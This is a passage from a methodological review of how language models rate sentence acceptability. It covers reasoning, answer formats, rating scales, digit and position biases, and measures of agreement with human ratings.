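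An explanation can lower accuracy, since a model that carefully follows a bad one will get more pairs wrong. Haiku's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 68.6% on Chinese noun classifiers, where the right choice depends more on vocabulary than on a general rule. On English ellipsis, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.0% when it reasoned with its own explanation, but rose to 98.0% with one written by o1.

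These results show that models can apply a rule when given one. They are weaker evidence about what an integer-only rating misses, because the explanation also tells the model which contrast to look for, and the model that wrote the explanation had seen sample pairs labelled good and bad. Participants in acceptability experiments don't get this information. Worked examples can have a similar effect. For the two large models in English, three labelled pairs worked better than the rule and reasoning together.

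### Reasoning models in four languages

Some models now generate reasoning without being asked. *Unveiling the Linguistic Acceptability Judgments of Large Language Models in Multilingual Contexts* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them with a general model on sentences in English, Chinese, Japanese and Russian. Each prompt showed one sentence, offered "Acceptable" and "Unacceptable", and told the model to output only the option. Both reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, were built on Qwen2.5-32B, so size and architecture are the same across the comparison.

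Over the seven test sets, the general model Qwen2.5-32B averaged 81.7% accuracy, QwQ 80.2% and DeepSeek-R1 80.1%. QwQ beat Qwen2.5-32B on two sets, by 0.2 points each time, and DeepSeek-R1 beat it on none. Between 67% and 83% of the sentences in each language were acceptable, so a model could score well on accuracy by labeling every sentence acceptable. Xing and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation, which does not reward this, and the models' averages fall in the same order (.52, .49 and .48).

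These differences are small, and the reasoning models' further training could have changed their judgments in other ways, so the study doesn't show that reasoning harms acceptability judgments. But neither model gained anything from reasoning in this study, even though both could write far more before answering than a number-only reply allows.

One of the published reasoning traces suggests why. The sentence was "Mary listens to the Grateful Dead, she gets depressed", which the English dataset labels acceptable. The model's output identified two clauses joined by a comma and mentioned that people write this way informally, but then applied the rule against comma splices and called the sentence unacceptable. Experimenters often tell human participants to disregard this kind of schoolbook rule. The best argument for forbidding explanation is that a model that reasons in words may judge whether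 a sentence is correct writing instead of how it sounds.

### What happens to ratings

Few studies have compared numeric acceptability ratings with and without reasoning, and those few tested sentences whose grammar isn't in doubt. Orth and colleagues had their two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, rate the conditionals both directly and after reasoning. With reasoning, the difference between Llama's ratings of supporting and unrelated conditionals rose from about 1 point to about 31, while Qwen's rose only from 30 to 35. The reasoning prompts apparently also contained worked examples, which on their own raised Llama's difference to 19 points.

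But reasoning didn't reliably make the ratings more like people's. People rate supporting conditionals above contradictory ones regardless of how probable the second half is. With reasoning, Llama 70B stopped making this distinction at medium probabilities, and Qwen 72B stopped making it at high ones. Repeated acceptability ratings also became slightly less consistent, with the intraclass correlation falling from .92 to .88 for Llama 70B and from .98 to .97 for Qwen 72B. At temperature 1, the explanation differs from run to run, which adds another source of variation.

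*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* gave the instruction "Respond with only the number, nothing else" to models that answer directly and to two reasoning models from 2026. Averaged over four large direct models, the acceptability ratings correlated with people's at .84, compared with .71 for the two reasoning models. Both groups' estimates of how common each property is matched people's equally well (.87), so the gap isn't due to missing facts. But the groups contain different models, so reasoning may not be the cause either. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off reached .66, slightly below the .68 of the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash with reasoning.

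In a larger comparison, *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested eight ways of having ten open models predict how real people had answered opinion surveys, and collected 32 million responses. In three surveys about voting, models that gave a reason before choosing matched the respondents slightly less well than models that chose at once. In the fourth, which used a five-point scale, giving a reason first helped a little. Ahnert and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't consistently improve the match.

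The direction of the effect on ratings depends on the model and the task, so a researcher can't assume that an integer-only prompt gives either a worse or a purer version of the rating the model would reach after reasoning.

### When the first token isn't the answer

Forbidding explanation works only if the model complies. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared two ways of scoring multiple-choice questions: taking the option letter with the highest probability as the first token, and reading the answer the model wrote. On a general-knowledge test with an instruction to "only give a single letter", the two methods disagreed on 51.4% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and on 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version. For the three Mistral models, the methods disagreed on 9% to 15% of questions.

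The mismatch arises because a model may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer, so the researcher ends up comparing the probabilities of letters that the model was not going to write. The smaller Llama's accuracy was 41.0% when scored by its written answers and 34.9% when scored by first tokens. Wang, Ma and colleagues also found that when the prompt showed the answer format with the example "Answer: C", the largest Llama favoured C as its first token about 85% of the time on opinion questions. A rating prompt that illustrates its format with "Rating: 4" could similarly bias the model towards 4.

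A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers also changed less than first tokens when the researchers altered the questions, except in the one model whose first tokens matched its text. These are old models, but Ahnert and colleagues also found that rewording or reordering the options changed the answers much more often when they used first tokens than when they restricted the model to the permitted answers.

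This matters when researchers compute an expected rating from token probabilities. It doesn't affect a rating read from a reply that consists only of "5", since the first token is then the whole answer. Low total probability on the digit tokens is usually a sign of the problem.

### Requests for a strict format

Researchers sometimes ask for replies in JSON so that software can parse them, but this can lower accuracy on reasoning tasks. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested JSON and three other formats on mathematics, science and logic problems. In six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it by blocking every token that would break the format lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three of the four closed models lost almost no accuracy when only asked for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that letting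 a model reason first and format the answer afterwards recovered 80% of the loss for Claude Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini on hard mathematics problems.

This loss comes mostly from having to reason and follow a format in the same text. An integer-only reply contains no written reasoning, so the figures don't directly apply to it.

A format request can also change answers that involve no reasoning. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave models open requests such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", with and without the clause "Reply with JSON only". Adding the clause made the models' answers more alike. For "Pick a word", the most popular answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% of replies to 64%. Some models' answers changed completely. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in plain text but always did in JSON.

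Borderline acceptability ratings resemble these requests more than they resemble mathematics, since a 4 and a 5 may both be reasonable. If ratings behave the same way, asking for JSON would make different models' ratings look more similar than they are. Parikh didn't test ratings, but researchers who compare several models should at least use the same format for all of them.

### "Only a number" for a reasoning model

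The instruction to return only an integer applies to the visible reply, so a reasoning model may write hundreds of words of hidden reasoning before printing "5" and still comply. Ahnert and colleagues note that reasoning models produced open-ended reasoning first under all eight of their methods, including those meant to read the answer from the first token. For these models, the researchers used the first token after the reasoning instead.

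The same prompt can therefore test either a direct rating or a rating given after reasoning, depending on the model. GPT-4 answered Cuneo and colleagues' prompt directly with only a number, whereas a current reasoning model would reason first. If its ratings differed from GPT-4's, we couldn't tell whether the cause was the reasoning or some other difference between the models. Running the same model with reasoning on and then off separates these causes. Ahnert and colleagues did this with two Qwen 3 models, but not every provider lets users turn reasoning off.

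A researcher who expects one digit may set a very low limit on output tokens. If the limit also covers hidden reasoning, the model can run out of tokens before it reaches the number. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that cut-off reasoning caused an implausibly low early score of .272 for a Qwen model. In a grammar test, difficult sentences would probably lose more of their ratings, because they are likely to prompt longer reasoning. A script that searches for any digit could also pick one out of the unfinished reasoning and record it as a rating.

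A paper that reports integer-only ratings needs to give the exact model version, whether reasoning was on and at what level, and the token limit, including whether it covered hidden reasoning. It should also report how many replies were empty or cut off. If the ratings come from token probabilities, the paper should state whether the researchers read them before or after any reasoning, and how many reasoning runs they averaged over. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* is a good example of part of this. It states that the researchers switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning to keep the task closer to the human one, and describes both the setting and the line they added to the prompt to do it.

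## Whether the scale and the question wording decide the result

Prompts that ask for a single whole number can differ in how many numbers they allow and what the numbers mean. Cuneo and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7, Johnsen used 1 to 5, and Orth and colleagues used 0 to 100. If these choices strongly affect ratings, two studies may disagree because of their scales rather than the models or the grammar.

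The most direct evidence on acceptability ratings from models comes from one study of two older models. Most of the other evidence concerns people, or language models that judge other things, such as summaries.

### How much the task matters for people

In *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018) tested whether people's judgments change when they repeat a task. They took one pair of sentences from each of the 150 *Linguistic Inquiry* examples that Sprouse and colleagues had sampled. Participants judged some of the sentences, spent a while spotting differences between pictures, and then judged the same sentences again. Separate groups did the tasks only once, which showed how much the results depend on who takes part.

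For each pair, the researchers checked whether the responses significantly favoured one sentence:

| Task | Pairs with no significant preference | Result changed, same people | Result changed, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating on five points | 24 | 11 | 17 |
| Magnitude estimation | 44 | 18 | 28 |
| Magnitude estimation, standardised for each person | 35 | 15 | 21 |
| Choice within the pair | 11 | 13 | 15 |

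In the full data, some preferences gained or lost significance, but none reversed. Choices within pairs did sometimes reverse in smaller samples. The tasks differed significantly in how many pairs showed no preference, but not in how many results changed.

Standardising improved magnitude estimation because people use an open-ended range of numbers in different ways. Repeated queries to one model don't have this problem, but comparisons between models do.

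Langsford and colleagues also inferred a continuous scale of acceptability from people's choices between randomly paired sentences. It agreed well with the five-point ratings, so limiting people to five options apparently didn't distort the results much. However, each five-point score was an average over different people, so it could fall between two points when some chose 3 and others chose 4. A model at temperature zero gives the same whole number nearly every time, so a short scale probably loses more information with a model than with a group of people.

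### The number of points

A longer scale lets a rater report smaller differences. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Evaluating Grammatical Well-Formedness in Large Language Models*, tested this with sentences from the British National Corpus that Lau, Clark and Lappin had already shown to people. Some were originals, and others had been machine-translated into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back into English. One original reads "This essential motion cannot take place except in a liquid medium". Translated into Japanese and back, it became "This exercise is essential cannot take place except for the liquid medium".

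The two models were GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They judged 2,469 sentences as natural or unnatural, and then judged the same sentences as extremely unnatural, somewhat unnatural, somewhat natural or extremely natural. Finally, they rated 248 of the sentences with whole numbers from 1 to 100. Each sentence had 50 runs in each task, all in separate sessions. These are the correlations between the models' average ratings and people's:

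| Scale | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Natural or unnatural | .83 | .66 |
| Four points | .84 | .49 |
| 1 to 100 | .81 | .72 |

The scale made almost no difference for GPT-3.5. Vicuna did worse with four options than with two because it rated nearly everything "somewhat natural", including the sentences translated through Japanese. Its correlation was still .49 because small differences between the 50-run averages carried some information. A single answer would have lost much of that information. On the 100-point scale, Vicuna again rated the originals highest and the sentences translated through Japanese lowest.

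Qiu and colleagues attribute the greater variation on the 100-point scale to the smaller number of sentences, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the true correlation were .49, a random sample of 248 sentences would usually give a value between about .39 and .58, well short of .72. Either the finer scale captured differences in Vicuna's ratings that four options had hidden, or Vicuna handled numbers better than phrases like "somewhat natural". These explanations can't be separated, because only the 100-point task used numerical answers. Four-point ratings already exist for the same 248 sentences, so recomputing the four-point correlation on those sentences alone would at least rule out an effect of the sample.

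The scale also changed whether GPT-3.5 was more or less lenient than people. With two options, its odds of calling an original English sentence natural were about 1.5 times as high as people's. On four points, its average rating for the originals was 2.96, compared with people's 3.40, and on the 100-point scale it was about 77, compared with 87. All three results could come from GPT-3.5 rating most originals as "somewhat natural". Its answer would then be "natural" when there are two options and 3 when there are four, while many people answer 4. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models judge sentences differently because people learn language from more varied experience, including gesture and tone of voice, which may be true but doesn't explain why the difference changes direction with the scale.

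The choice of sentences mattered more than the scale did for GPT-3.5. In Qiu and colleagues' study of 148 contrasts, an earlier version of ChatGPT reached .72 on a seven-point scale. The model version and the wording also differed, but the gap of about .1 is much larger than the .03 between GPT-3.5's best and worst scales. Machine translation often introduces obvious errors, so machine-translated sentences are probably an easier test than sentences from a syntax journal.

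Research on judge models suggests that scale length has a modest effect, though this research did not test grammar specifically. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items tested qualities such as toxicity, similarity of meaning and the quality of answers. Agreement between the average person and the average model was .853 on the 0 to 5 scale, .805 on 0 to 10 and .840 on 0 to 100, measured by an intraclass correlation that also penalises differences in level. The best scale varied by task, and for open-ended answers it was 0 to 10. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so these figures show the effect of a larger range, not of more whole numbers.

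The models were also less consistent across scales on subjective tasks. Their average agreement with themselves was .95 for toxicity and .74 for open-ended answers. They ran at temperature 1, so some of the disagreement would have appeared even if the scale had stayed the same.

### Favoured numbers

A model may prefer certain digits whatever it is rating. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured this by asking five open models for random numbers within the range of a scale. The models didn't give each number equal probability, and the bias differed by model, task and range.

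The bias matters for minimal pairs because subtracting one rating from the other doesn't remove it. Here is an invented example, in which a model prefers the digit 5 and gives it four times the weight it should have:

| | 4 | 5 | 6 | Most probable digit | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good sentence, no preference | .20 | .30 | .50 | 6 | 5.30 |
| Bad sentence, no preference | .50 | .30 | .20 | 4 | 4.70 |
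| Good sentence, preference for 5 | .11 | .63 | .26 | 5 | 5.16 |
| Bad sentence, preference for 5 | .26 | .63 | .11 | 5 | 4.84 |

The preference cuts the difference in expected ratings from .60 to .32. At temperature zero, a difference of two points becomes a tie.

Asato and colleagues correct for this by lowering the probability of digits that the model overuses when it picks random numbers. For a seven-point scale, the corrected probability of digit $k$ is

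$$\tilde{p}(k) \propto p(k)\left(\frac{1/7}{P_{\text{random}}(k)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

where $P_{\text{random}}(k)$ is how often the model picks $k$ at random and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If the random-number prompts revealed the same fourfold preference for 5, a strength of 1 would restore the first two rows of the table.

When the random-number prompt included the task instructions, the correction raised Llama 3.1 8B's rank correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity from .07 to .47. The other four models gained .06 or less. An older correction, based on how a model scores a meaningless input such as "N/A", did better on average on two of the four tasks. None of the tasks involved grammar, and setting $\lambda$ requires some human ratings.

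Researchers can't assume in advance that models will favor or avoid the ends of a scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites earlier work in which models avoided the ends. The Llama model that rated sentences with "even" and "only" used them more than people did.

### Labels and their order

Cuneo and colleagues labelled only the ends of their scale, so GPT-4 had to infer what a 4 meant. Labelling every point removes that uncertainty, but raters can overuse a vague label, as Vicuna may have done with "somewhat natural".

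The order of the labels can also affect the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judge models tend to choose scores at certain positions in the list of options, much as they tend to choose certain letters in a multiple-choice test. Using a few random orders reduced the resulting error for most models, but agreement with people improved mainly for those with a strong position bias.

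*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that the order of the options and the symbols used for the scores both shifted judges' ratings. It recommends unusual formats, such as listing the best score first or replacing numbers with letters or Roman numerals. In a grammar test, using letters would avoid a model's bias toward certain numbers, though the model could also be biased toward certain letters.

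*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words, suggests starting with the instructions from a human study and then comparing versions of the prompt by how well the resulting ratings correlate with people's. This is sensible when the goal is to replace human raters, but riskier when testing whether a model resembles people, because the best of many prompts will agree with people partly by luck. Researchers need to choose the prompt using one set of sentences and report its agreement with people on another.

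### Direction

On most scales, a higher number means a better sentence. Reversing the scale so that 1 is best tests whether a model follows the labels or gives better sentences higher numbers regardless.

*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* comes close to this test, but it uses ratings of a person's ability. Participants read sentences like "Even Mike can bake a cake", which suggests that Mike isn't good at much, or "Only Mike can bake a cake", which suggests that he is. Brousse and Radpour made four versions of the five-point scale, running it either across or down the page and swapping the ends in half of them. Each of the 108 participants used one version. Llama 3.3 70B rated all 60 sentences in all four versions, 20 times each at temperature 1, replying with a single whole number each time.

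The difference between "even" and "only" remained after every change for both people and Llama. But Llama's two averages were further apart than people's, partly because Llama gave every "only" sentence the highest rating on every run. Varying the temperature from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences hardly changed the answers.

This is good evidence that layout doesn't matter when the answer is clear. It is weaker evidence for borderline sentences, where a slight bias towards one digit could change the answer. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the numbers moved with the labels. If they did, 5 meant high ability in every version and only the layout changed.

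Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers themselves for seven judge models on five sets of texts, including summaries and chatbot replies. On a five-point scale they converted each reversed score $s$ back with $6 - s$ and counted how often it matched the original score. They also ran the original prompt twice, since models can disagree with themselves even at temperature zero. Their measure of bias is

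$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of items with the same score on both runs of the original prompt, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share with the same score after reversal.

Reversal caused more disagreement than a plain repeat in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and test set, and the difference exceeded two percentage points in 30. On summaries, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 matched their original scores at similar rates after reversal, 80.8% and 81.9% of the time. On a plain repeat, however, Gemma matched its original scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%, so reversal lowered agreement by 16.9 points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4.

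These percentages count a one-point shift as a full disagreement, so they don't show how far the scores moved. Averaging the two directions brought scores slightly closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons with a single run, though averaging any two runs would remove some noise.

Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judgments are more robust when a model can check them against something, as when it judges whether a summary matches its source, than when they call for an overall impression. Some of their results don't fit this hypothesis. If it's right, acceptability ratings are likely to be among the less robust judgments, because there is no source text to check a sentence against.

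Reversing a scale can also change both what the numbers mean and the order of the labels. "From 1, very unnatural, to 7, very natural" mentions the bad end first, and the reversed version, "from 1, very natural, to 7, very unnatural", mentions the good end first. Since models can respond to label order, a careful test would also describe each scale starting from its other end.

### Reference sentences and practice items

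A reference sentence gives the numbers a fixed point, and practice items show the rater how wide the range is. To make sure participants understood magnitude estimation, Langsford and colleagues had them rate the lengths of lines against a reference line assigned the value 100. Participants could continue only after giving an estimate within 30 of the correct value.

There is little sign that this kind of help improved ChatGPT's acceptability ratings. In Qiu and colleagues' study, they correlated with people's slightly less strongly with a reference sentence and six practice sentences than on the seven-point scale. But one task had an open-ended scale and the other didn't, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reference. (The practice sentences came without scores, so the prompt gave ChatGPT a sense of the range but no worked examples.)

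A reference can also bias the ratings. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that judges' scores shift with the score attached to a reference answer. A researcher could test for this in grammar by giving the same reference sentence a score of 50 in half the prompts and 100 in the other half. If the model rates sentences in proportion to the reference, its ratings should be twice as high when the reference score is 100.

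### One sentence or two

Showing both sentences of a pair draws attention to the difference between them. In the human data above, 11 of 150 pairs remained undecided when people chose between the two sentences, compared with 24 when they rated each sentence separately.

Forced choice between two sentences avoids models' tendency to say yes. Scheinberg and colleagues saw that tendency in preliminary tests with single sentences, so they switched to pairs. Pasternak's yes/no questions did worse than forced choice, though better wording might have helped.

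A forced choice shows two sentences and allows two answers, while a rating task shows one sentence and may allow seven, so either feature could explain a difference in results. In *The effect of three basic task features*, Marty, Chemla and Sprouse (2020) ran ten experiments on people that varied three things separately and together: whether participants see one sentence or two, how many responses they can give, and whether the responses have labels. Similar experiments on models could include a prompt that shows both sentences and asks for a rating of each, which would change only the number of sentences in the prompt and keep the scale constant.

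Showing a model two sentences together gives away which contrast the researcher is testing. A model might miss an agreement error in a single sentence but detect it next to the correct version. Single ratings therefore better test whether a model detects a problem without help.

### "Grammatical", "acceptable" or "natural"

"Grammatical", "acceptable" and "natural" mean different things, at least to linguists. Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but hardly natural. Cuneo and colleagues' prompt mixed two of these terms, asking whether a question was acceptable but labelling the scale with "unnatural" and "natural".

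*In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* (Langsford, Stephens and colleagues, 2019) tested whether ordinary speakers make this distinction. Each participant rated one block of 30 sentences for overall acceptability and another for how confident they were that each sentence was grammatical, after reading an explanation based on Chomsky's example. Sentences like "The key to the cabinets are rusty", where the verb agrees with the wrong noun, got higher ratings for acceptability than for grammaticality. Doubly nested sentences like the one about the rat got somewhat higher ratings for grammaticality, although both ratings were low.

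These shifts go in the directions linguists would expect, but they don't prove that people were judging two separate qualities. If the agreement errors scored 4.0 for acceptability and 3.0 for grammaticality, and the nested sentences scored 1.5 and 2.0, the agreement errors would score higher on both questions. People could then be judging a single quality, how good the sentence is, and using the scale differently for each question. The researchers tested for sentence types that change places in the ranking between the two questions and found no clear evidence of any. In their simulations, though, the test often missed a second quality when its correlation with the first was above about .9.

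No comparable test shows how much the choice between "grammatical" and "natural" affects model ratings. "Grammatical" could lead a model to rate sentences by schoolbook rules, and "natural" could lead it to rate them by what people usually write. Agreement errors and nested sentences would make good test items because people's ratings of them move in opposite directions when the word changes, whereas a model that is only more lenient with one word would shift both ratings the same way.

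### Separating a scale effect from a grammatical one

A researcher can check for most of these problems by collecting ratings of the same minimal pairs on two scales, each in both directions. Scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 9 work well together. Every answer fits in one digit, and each step on the shorter scale equals exactly two on the longer one. To compare them, convert every rating $r$ to a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

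$$u = \frac{r - \min}{\max - \min} \quad \text{or, if low numbers are best,} \quad u = \frac{\max - r}{\max - \min}$$

Here $\min$ and $\max$ are the ends of the scale. The grammatical effect in each condition is the difference within the pair:

$$d = u_{\text{good}} - u_{\text{bad}}$$

Here is how three invented models might rate one pair of sentences on the nine-point scale. Each cell gives the good sentence's rating, then the bad one's. Differences are in points on that scale.

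| Model | 9 is best | 1 is best, as written | 1 is best, converted | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the labels | 7, 5 | 3, 5 | 7, 5 | +2, +2 |
| Follows the labels but writes every number one too high | 8, 6 | 4, 6 | 6, 4 | +2, +2 |
| Ignores the reversal | 7, 5 | 7, 5 | 3, 5 | +2, −2 |

Reversing the scale lowers the second model's average rating from 7 to 5, purely as a scale effect, but the difference within the pair stays the same. The third model's differences average to zero even though it distinguishes the sentences well. Researchers therefore need to report the results for each scale direction as well as the average.

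If $d$ is positive and similar in all four conditions, the scale isn't producing the contrast. If the contrast appears only on the nine-point scale, the number of ties on the shorter scale will show whether rounding hid it there. Running every condition twice gives the baseline that Kim and colleagues recommend, so that ordinary inconsistency isn't mistaken for an effect of the scale. With 150 pairs, or 300 sentences, this takes 300 × 4 × 2 = 2,400 short prompts.

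Taking the difference between the ratings in a pair doesn't correct for a favoured digit or for two sentences that both get the top rating. This matters especially for interactions like the one Cuneo and colleagues reported, which might look stronger than it is if nearly all the ordinary sentences got a 7. Repeating their experiment on a current model with both scales and both directions would show whether the interaction still appears when the ratings of ordinary sentences have more room to differ.

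## Whether agreement with human averages shows human-like judgment

Whatever scale they use, most researchers summarise the result by correlating the model's ratings with people's average ratings. A high correlation is evidence that the model ranks sentences roughly as people do, but weaker evidence that it agrees with them on the small contrasts that syntactic theories depend on.

### A high correlation with every contrast reversed

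Here are six sentences with invented ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Sentence | People's average | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Nora hoped to win the race. | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Nora hoped to have won the race. | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Which book did Omar say she read? | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Which book did Omar mumble she read? | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Race the win to hoped Nora. | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Read she say Omar did book which? | 1.0 | 1.5 |

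The sentences about hoping form one minimal pair and the questions about the book form another. The model rates the worse sentence higher in both pairs. Its ratings still correlate with people's at .92 because of the scrambled strings. Without them, the correlation is −.60.

The same thing happens with real data on moral judgments. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models in six languages about up to 105 short stories, which described clear wrongs, acceptable acts or contested cases. Judgments by different models in the same language correlated at .81 over all the stories, but at only .69 within the acceptable ones, .62 within the contested ones and .46 within the clear wrongs. A correlation within one construction, like the ones Boguraev and Mahowald found for coordination islands, is therefore stronger evidence of human-like judgment than an equally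 high correlation over a mixture of good and terrible sentences.

One remedy is to check the size of each contrast as well as its direction. *The Acceptability Delta Criterion* (Vázquez Martínez, 2021) did this for 2,365 sentence pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook, putting people's ratings and models' scores on a common scale of standard deviations. At the strictest setting, a model got a pair right only if the difference between its two scores was within half a standard deviation of the difference between people's ratings. A version of Google's early model BERT, trained further on linguists' judgments, scored the better sentence higher in 94% of pairs but met the strictest criterion in only 31%. For a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, the figures were 75% and 30%.

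The trigram model scored 75% on direction even though it cannot represent the structure of a whole sentence, so agreement on direction alone is weak evidence of human-like judgment. The low scores for size are harder to interpret. BERT's extra training taught it to sort sentences into good and bad, which probably pushed its scores towards the extremes. A second group of people would also miss the half-deviation mark on some pairs, so a model's score should be compared with theirs.

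### How close one person comes to the average

Noise in human averages limits how well anything can correlate with them. The limit is the square root of the averages' reliability. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* calculates that a reliability of .8 allows a correlation of at most .89. The limit is higher for the *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences. Tjuatja and colleagues reported that average ratings from two random halves of the human raters correlated at .86, which implies a reliability of about .92 for the whole group and a limit of .96. Noise in people's ratings therefore explains little of why ChatGPT reached only .72 on the Likert task.

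But .72 looks better beside a single participant. If any two people's ratings correlate at $\rho$, one person's ratings correlate with the average of $k$ others at

$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

With about 13 raters per sentence, the correlation of .86 between halves implies that two people's ratings correlate at roughly .5. One person's ratings would then correlate with the average of the other 12 at about .68. By this rough estimate, ChatGPT was as close to the group as a typical participant, though averaging over 50 runs gave it an advantage.

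Averages can also show patterns that single raters don't. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* looked at how people judging a statement like "Tigers have stripes" combine how many tigers have stripes with how strongly stripes suggest a tiger. The human averages showed a clear interaction between the two. In individual models' whole-number ratings, the interaction was usually in the same direction but rarely significant, whereas ratings averaged across models showed it clearly. A single model that doesn't show a pattern found in human averages may therefore still be similar to individual people.

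### Comparing whole distributions

Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, argue that a good model should reproduce both the average and the distribution of human responses. They gave five models from 2025 or earlier the forced-choice task that Qiu and colleagues had given ChatGPT, with 1,184 sentence pairs and 50 separate sessions per pair. For each pair, they calculated how often a model picked the sentence linguists call better, then averaged these rates within types of construction, such as islands, ellipsis and binding (the rules for which noun a word like "himself" can refer to).

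To compare a model's rates with people's, they used the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If we picture each set of rates as a pile of earth, it is the average distance the earth has to move to turn one pile into the other. For two lists of equal length, we sort both from lowest to highest and average the differences between entries in the same position:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|p_{(i)} - q_{(i)}\right|$$

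Here $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest human rate and $q_{(i)}$ the $i$-th lowest model rate. An invented example:

| | Agreement | Islands | Ellipsis | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | .98 | .92 | .80 | |
| Model A | .99 | .99 | .98 | .087 |
| Model B | .80 | .92 | .98 | 0 |

Model A's scores are all close to the maximum. Sorting gives differences of .18, .07 and .01, which average .087. Model B has a distance of zero even though its best construction is people's worst, because sorting discards which rate belongs to which construction.

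These are Liu and Reiter's results with Qiu and colleagues' original prompt:

| Model | Distance from people | Correlation over construction types | Correlation over sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | .019 | .92 | .52 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .021 | .63 | .56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .023 | .73 | .39 |
| GPT-4o | .038 | .73 | .48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .042 | .79 | .53 |

People picked the sentence linguists preferred about 93% of the time, and most of the models did so more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o picked it almost every time on most constructions, so they matched the human distribution less well than Llama 4 Maverick. But the differences are small. After sorting, Claude's rates differed from the human rates by about four percentage points on average, and Liu and Reiter count differences of up to five points as highly similar.

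The distance can also mislead by itself. GPT-3.5 is closer to people than GPT-4o by this measure, yet of all the models, its choices on individual pairs correlated least with people's. The correlations over construction types are higher but less reliable, because there are only about a dozen types. With 12 points, a correlation of .79 has a 95% confidence interval from about .4 to .94.

Part of the ceiling effect may come from the temperature, which Liu and Reiter set to 0.5. If a model picks the better sentence with probability $p$ at temperature 1, then at 0.5 the probability becomes

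$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

The temperature setting raises a probability of .80 to .94 and one of .93 to .99, so a model whose own probabilities matched people's 93% exactly would have looked more consistent than people in this experiment. Temperature can't explain why Llama stayed closer to people than Claude did, because both ran at the same setting.

Chance has the opposite effect on the human rates, because each pair had only about 13 human responses. If every pair had a true rate of 93%, about 39% of pairs would show unanimous agreement and about 23% would show a rate of 85% or less. So some of the spread in human rates across pairs is sampling noise, and a model's rates have much less of this noise with 50 sessions per pair.

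Binding was the models' weakest area. The items they did worst on included "Jack asked Sally to be allowed to take care of himself", where Jack wants the permission, so "himself" is right and "herself" is wrong. Liu and Reiter suggest that the models matched the pronoun to the nearer name, Sally. Results on quantifiers varied more between items for some models than for people. One quantifier item contrasts "The men seem to have all eaten supper" with a version that begins "All the men" and so has one "all" too many. But the sample contains only seven binding contrasts and three quantifier contrasts, too few to support general conclusions about either area.

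Liu and Reiter also tried a shorter prompt that addressed the model as a participant instead of a linguist. Another version moved those instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task. The effects were small and differed by model. Claude's distance from people rose from .042 to .052 with the shorter prompt and .050 with the system-prompt version, while Llama's went from .019 to .020 and .015. The role and the length of the instructions changed together, so we can't tell which mattered. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the published figures under the two newer prompts are identical, probably because of a copying error, so the prompt comparison is reliable only for the other three models.

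### Disagreement and uncertainty

An average of 4 can come from very different sets of human ratings:

| Situation | Ratings from ten people | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds the sentence mediocre | ten 4s | 4 | 0 |
| Two dialects differ | five 1s, five 7s | 4 | 3.0 |
| Nobody is sure | two each of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 4 | 1.4 |

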